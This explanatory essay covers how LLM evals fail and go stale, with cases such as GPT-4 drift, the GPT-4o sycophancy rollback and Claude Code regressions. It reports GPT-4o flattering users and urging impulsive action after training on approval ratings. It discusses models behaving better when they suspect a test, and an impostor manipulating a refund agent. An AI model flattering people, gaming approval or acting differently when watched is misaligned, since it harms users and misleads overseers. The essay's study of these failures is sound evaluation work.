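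Most of the June replies contained working code. But the June version surrounded it with formatting marks that chat windows use to display code in a box, and Python can't run a program that includes them. Chen and colleagues then removed everything except the code and resubmitted it.

| | March, as written | June, as written | March, code only | June, code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 10% | 52% | 70% |
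| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 2% | 46% | 48% |

After the update, GPT-4 scored 42 points lower with the marks left in and 18 points higher with them removed. (The gain amounts to nine problems, so chance may explain part of it.) The drop to 10% didn't matter to someone reading the answers in a chat window, but a product that ran the replies directly stopped working. Its developers could fix it with a few lines of code that strip the marks, and an eval that used the same lines would have scored the June version at 70%.

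The update had the opposite effect on another task. Chen and colleagues tested an agent from LangChain, a popular toolkit, that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The agent required the model to name its next action in a fixed format. In one example, the March version of GPT-4 found the right answer but didn't follow the format, so the agent returned an error message. GPT-4's score on this task rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, and the researchers give formatting as one of the reasons.

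The study's most publicised result was about prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the first version of the test was prime, so the right answer was always yes. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but saw no evidence that it had lost a capability.

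Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, and GPT-4's score still fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The March version therefore did better than always answering "prime", which would score 50% on this balanced set. The two teams probably disagree because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, which are hard to recognise, while Chen and colleagues picked composites at random, so more than half would have been even. Much of the March version's advantage came from reasoning step by step as instructed, which the June version did not do. Without that instruction, the March version scored 60% and the June version 51%.

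Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the distinction between capability and behaviour is little comfort to users whose prompts have stopped working. Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it is very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

### Averages that hide who is worse off

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) studied flagging toxic comments, a task closer to a real product. It tested five models from the GPT-3.5 family with four prompts and treated each pairing of an older model with a newer one as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 59% of the combinations.

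One update raised accuracy by an average of 12 points on comments from across the web and lowered it by 17 points on discussions from GitHub. Ma and colleagues suspect that OpenAI changed how it trained the model. The results may have moved in opposite directions because only 41 of the 1,000 web comments were toxic, compared with 74 of the 174 GitHub discussions. A model that became less likely to flag text as toxic would gain accuracy on the first set and lose it on the second. A program that never flagged anything would score 96% on the web comments, higher than every combination of model and prompt in the study, but it would miss every toxic comment.

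The errors on GitHub fit this explanation. Across all the updates, 90% of the answers that changed from right to wrong concerned toxic discussions.

Ma and colleagues therefore propose running regression tests on slices, which are groups of similar cases, such as toxic comments about someone's code. A test fails if accuracy on its slice drops by more than a set amount. Testing every answer separately would produce constant failures, because about 11% of answers changed from right to wrong in an update, and some answers usually became wrong even when overall accuracy improved. But small slices give noisy results. Only about 16 of the toxic GitHub discussions were about code, so one changed answer moves accuracy on that slice by about 6 points. If Rosa's shop wants to protect customers who have gift cards, it needs a good number of gift-card tasks.

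Better graders can prevent many of the failures that formatting marks caused in 2023, but they don't help if a model has a new habit that happens to benefit it because of a flaw elsewhere in the test.

### A nine-point gain that came from a defect

Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a write-up of a talk by Anthropic engineer Marius Buleandra, describes an eval for a data analyst agent, which answers questions by querying a database. When Buleandra tested a newer model on the eval, it scored nine points higher than its predecessor. Buleandra read the transcripts before reporting the gain. The newer model tended to add LIMIT, which caps the number of rows returned, to its queries. This avoided a defect in the evaluation harness, and much of the gain disappeared once Buleandra repaired the defect.

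Arize sells eval software, and its account is second-hand. The account doesn't describe the defect or include how much of the gain remained, so we can't tell from it how much better the newer model was. Suppose, for example, that the harness crashed whenever a query returned more than 10,000 rows. It would wrongly fail some of the older model's correct queries, while the newer model's would pass because they returned fewer rows.

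If the live product had the same defect, the new habit would have helped its customers too. But LIMIT isn't always harmless, since a customer who asks for every unpaid invoice doesn't want only the first hundred.

Buleandra's nine points are a reason to read transcripts when a score rises as well as when it falls, although teams tend to celebrate a rise rather than investigate it as they would a fall.

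### When the evals passed and users were worse off

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later the company began to withdraw it. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had run evals of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and safety before the release, had experts talk to the model, and tried it with a small number of users in an A/B test. The evals generally looked good and the users liked the model. Some experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction.

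No eval in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and its researchers were already studying related problems. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had started to use the same kind of rating as one of the signals for training the model. High ratings are weak evidence that training went well if the training taught the model to win approval.

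OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evals to its release process. It also planned an opt-in early test phase and promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when metrics were good.

Later that year, Anthropic's customers complained for weeks that Claude's answers had become worse, although the model hadn't changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the causes. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Another corrupted the text some servers produced. The third, a compiler bug, disrupted the step that picks the most likely next words.

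*Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that its evals "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". Anthropic said this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a coding agent writes a stray character, then notices and corrects it, it will pass an eval of the final result, even though the customer waits longer and pays for more tokens.

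An average can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a fault lowers the success rate from 80% to 60% for 16% of requests. The overall rate falls by 3.2 points, which is within the range of differences that Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs of a 500-task benchmark. An eval may miss a routing fault entirely if its requests reach the model by a different route from customers' requests.

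Anthropic promised more sensitive evals, evals at more points in its systems, and better tools for tracing complaints. InfoQ quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who objected that the company was relying on more evals when it seemed to lack unit tests. The objection is fair for the compiler bug, because picking the most likely words from a list of probabilities has a right answer, which a unit test can check exactly without a language model or a pass rate.

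Anthropic had a similar problem in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, its coding agent. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the agent's quality to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | Tests before release | What users noticed | Undone or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits | It seemed less intelligent | 7 April |
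| 26 March: old reasoning cleared when a user returns after an hour | Passed code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by staff | It forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools | 10 April |
| 16 April: a limit on the length of its messages | No drop in several weeks of testing | It wrote worse code | 20 April |

The evals of the first change gave the right result. Anthropic knew that quality would fall slightly, but it misjudged how much quality users would give up for speed, which no grader could have shown.

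The change of 26 March was meant to clear the old reasoning once, but a bug cleared it again at every later step in the session. To catch this, a test had to leave a session idle for more than an hour, then continue it for several steps. Developers can avoid the wait by moving the computer's clock forward. Some staff were also running an internal experiment that made the bug harder to reproduce.

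A single instruction in the system prompt limited messages to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in the final reply. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evals than before. One eval showed a 3% drop. With enough evals, a drop that size will appear by chance, and Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks or trials it used. But the drop appeared in two models, and deleting a sentence is a small change, so it was reasonable to act on the result.

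Anthropic has since committed to running a broad suite on each model whenever it changes the prompt, releasing risky changes gradually, and having more of its staff use the same version as customers. According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo, a user, had meanwhile analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had moved from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Anthropic's explanation doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she reported were close to those it describes. A sudden change in this kind of behaviour is a good reason to look for a cause, even though editing early isn't a fault in itself.

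Companies write post-mortems after their evals have failed, but customers never hear about the bad releases that evals stop. These post-mortems are therefore good evidence of how evals fail, but they are almost no help in estimating how often it happens.

### How an eval ages

An unchanged eval can become less informative as models improve. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 30% to over 80% within a year, and Anthropic warns that near the top, a large improvement in ability raises the score only slightly. Qodo, which makes code review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its evals asked for code in a single attempt, while the new model's gains were mostly on longer tasks. Qodo had to build a new eval to detect those gains, though its old tasks could still have served as regression tests.

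As models improve, broken tasks may make up a growing share of the few they still fail. OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, so a model that scores 84% might have little left to gain except by guessing what unfair tests require.

A fixed pass mark can also miss faults once models improve. Suppose Rosa's shop set a pass mark of 90% when its agent was scoring 92%, and a later model scores 99%. If a fault then makes the agent fail ten times as often, its score falls to 90% and it still passes. The shop would notice the fault if it compared each version's score with the previous one's.

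A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested. For example, a customer called Test User with order number 12345, in a shop with only three orders, is a fairly strong hint. If a model follows the rules more carefully when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how well it treats real customers. Using real cases removes some of the hints. Descript replays its users' actual video projects whenever it changes the model and, according to Anthropic's *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (2026), gets results for quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours. Even then, a model might notice that nobody answers its questions or that the dates are old.

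An eval can also become outdated when people change how they use a product. OpenAI says that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it hadn't made this use a main focus. Its evals of mathematics and coding may have stayed accurate while covering a smaller share of what people used the product for.

Evals that depend on implementation details become outdated fastest. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Designing Agents* (2026), Ben Hylak imagines a team whose evals require particular tool calls. When the team moves its product to Claude Code's scaffold, 80% of the evals (a figure he made up for the example) become useless. He suspects that most teams would not delay a better model by two weeks to repair their evals. If he is right, teams abandon brittle evals when the model changes, which is when they most need a test.

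### Can A/B tests and user feedback replace offline evals?

Offline evals run without real users, and some practitioners would rather put their effort into monitoring the live product. Hylak thinks much of the standard advice about building large sets of test cases dates from the time of simple chatbots, and says very few teams follow it. His impression comes from running Raindrop, which sells monitoring software, and companies that buy monitoring may not be typical. He still recommends end-to-end tests that run the agent through its real scaffold. In another talk at an AI Engineer (2026) conference, Zubin Koticha argued that an agent with many tools and sub-agents can take more paths than any fixed set of examples could cover, and that monitoring catches rare failures the examples leave out.

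The post-mortems partly support them, since users noticed problems that the companies' evals had missed. But each method of learning from users has its own gaps.

An A/B test needs a lot of traffic to detect a small difference. If the old agent succeeds on 80% of requests and the new one on 78%, the shop needs about 6,500 requests for each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop (at the usual 5% significance level). With 50 refund requests a day, that takes almost nine months, during which half of the customers get the worse agent. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% takes only about 80 requests for each version, or a little over three days. Hylak recommends experiments for products that handle tens of millions of messages a day and advises against them for products with five or ten users. A tool with five users can still matter a great deal, for instance if they are doctors.

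A/B tests also miss changes that affect both versions equally. If the company that hosts the model introduces a fault, the old and new agents both get worse and the difference between them stays the same. Running the same offline tasks every week could reveal the drop if it is larger than the usual variation.

User complaints arrive without any planning and include problems nobody thought to test. But few users complain, most who do have had a severe problem, and they rarely explain what went wrong. Anthropic started investigating the reports about Claude Code in early March and at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. Reports with reproducible examples eventually led it to the causes. In the 2025 incident, its privacy rules had restricted engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which protected users but slowed the investigation.

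User feedback also depends on whether users can spot errors. A programmer can see that a suggested line of code is wrong and delete it, but someone who asks an AI doctor about a rash may not know that the answer is wrong, and so won't report it.

Monitoring is more useful if it points to a cause. For each problem, Hylak wants to know when it began and what share of users it affects. If wrong refunds began on Tuesday, the developers can check what they changed that day. He warns against relying on software that groups conversations by topic, because it may put a wrong price and a wrong refund under "price issues" even though they have different causes. He has also found agents poor at spotting anomalies in large amounts of data, so he uses simple counts, such as how often a keyword appears, and asks an agent to investigate any sudden rise.

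The developers can turn each confirmed failure into an offline task and test later versions on it before customers use them. Offline evals are also the only safe way to test for some dangers in advance. The shop, for example, can't and shouldn't wait until enough real impostors have turned up for an A/B test.

### When users approve of a worse product

User ratings are an unreliable replacement for evals because people sometimes give high ratings to models that don't serve them well. The clearest example is the sycophantic GPT-4o, which users in the A/B test liked even though it could encourage them to act on impulse. In its first statement about the incident, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

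Strong attachment to a model is harder to interpret. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, many users were upset, and OpenAI soon promised to bring it back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one user who said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. That person may have been right, and it would be arrogant to assume that a product harms the people who love it. But a preference for GPT-4o doesn't establish that it improved anyone's health. To show that, researchers would have to follow its users over time and compare them with similar people who didn't use it.

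A shop can check ratings more easily. If the agent tells Rosa that her $40 refund is on its way, she may give it a thumbs-up before she discovers that the refund never went through. The developers can compare her rating with the database, and count how many customers who gave a thumbs-up write again a week later about the same refund. They also have to consider people who never get to rate the conversation. If an impostor persuades the agent to send him Rosa's refund, any rating will come from him, and he will be satisfied.
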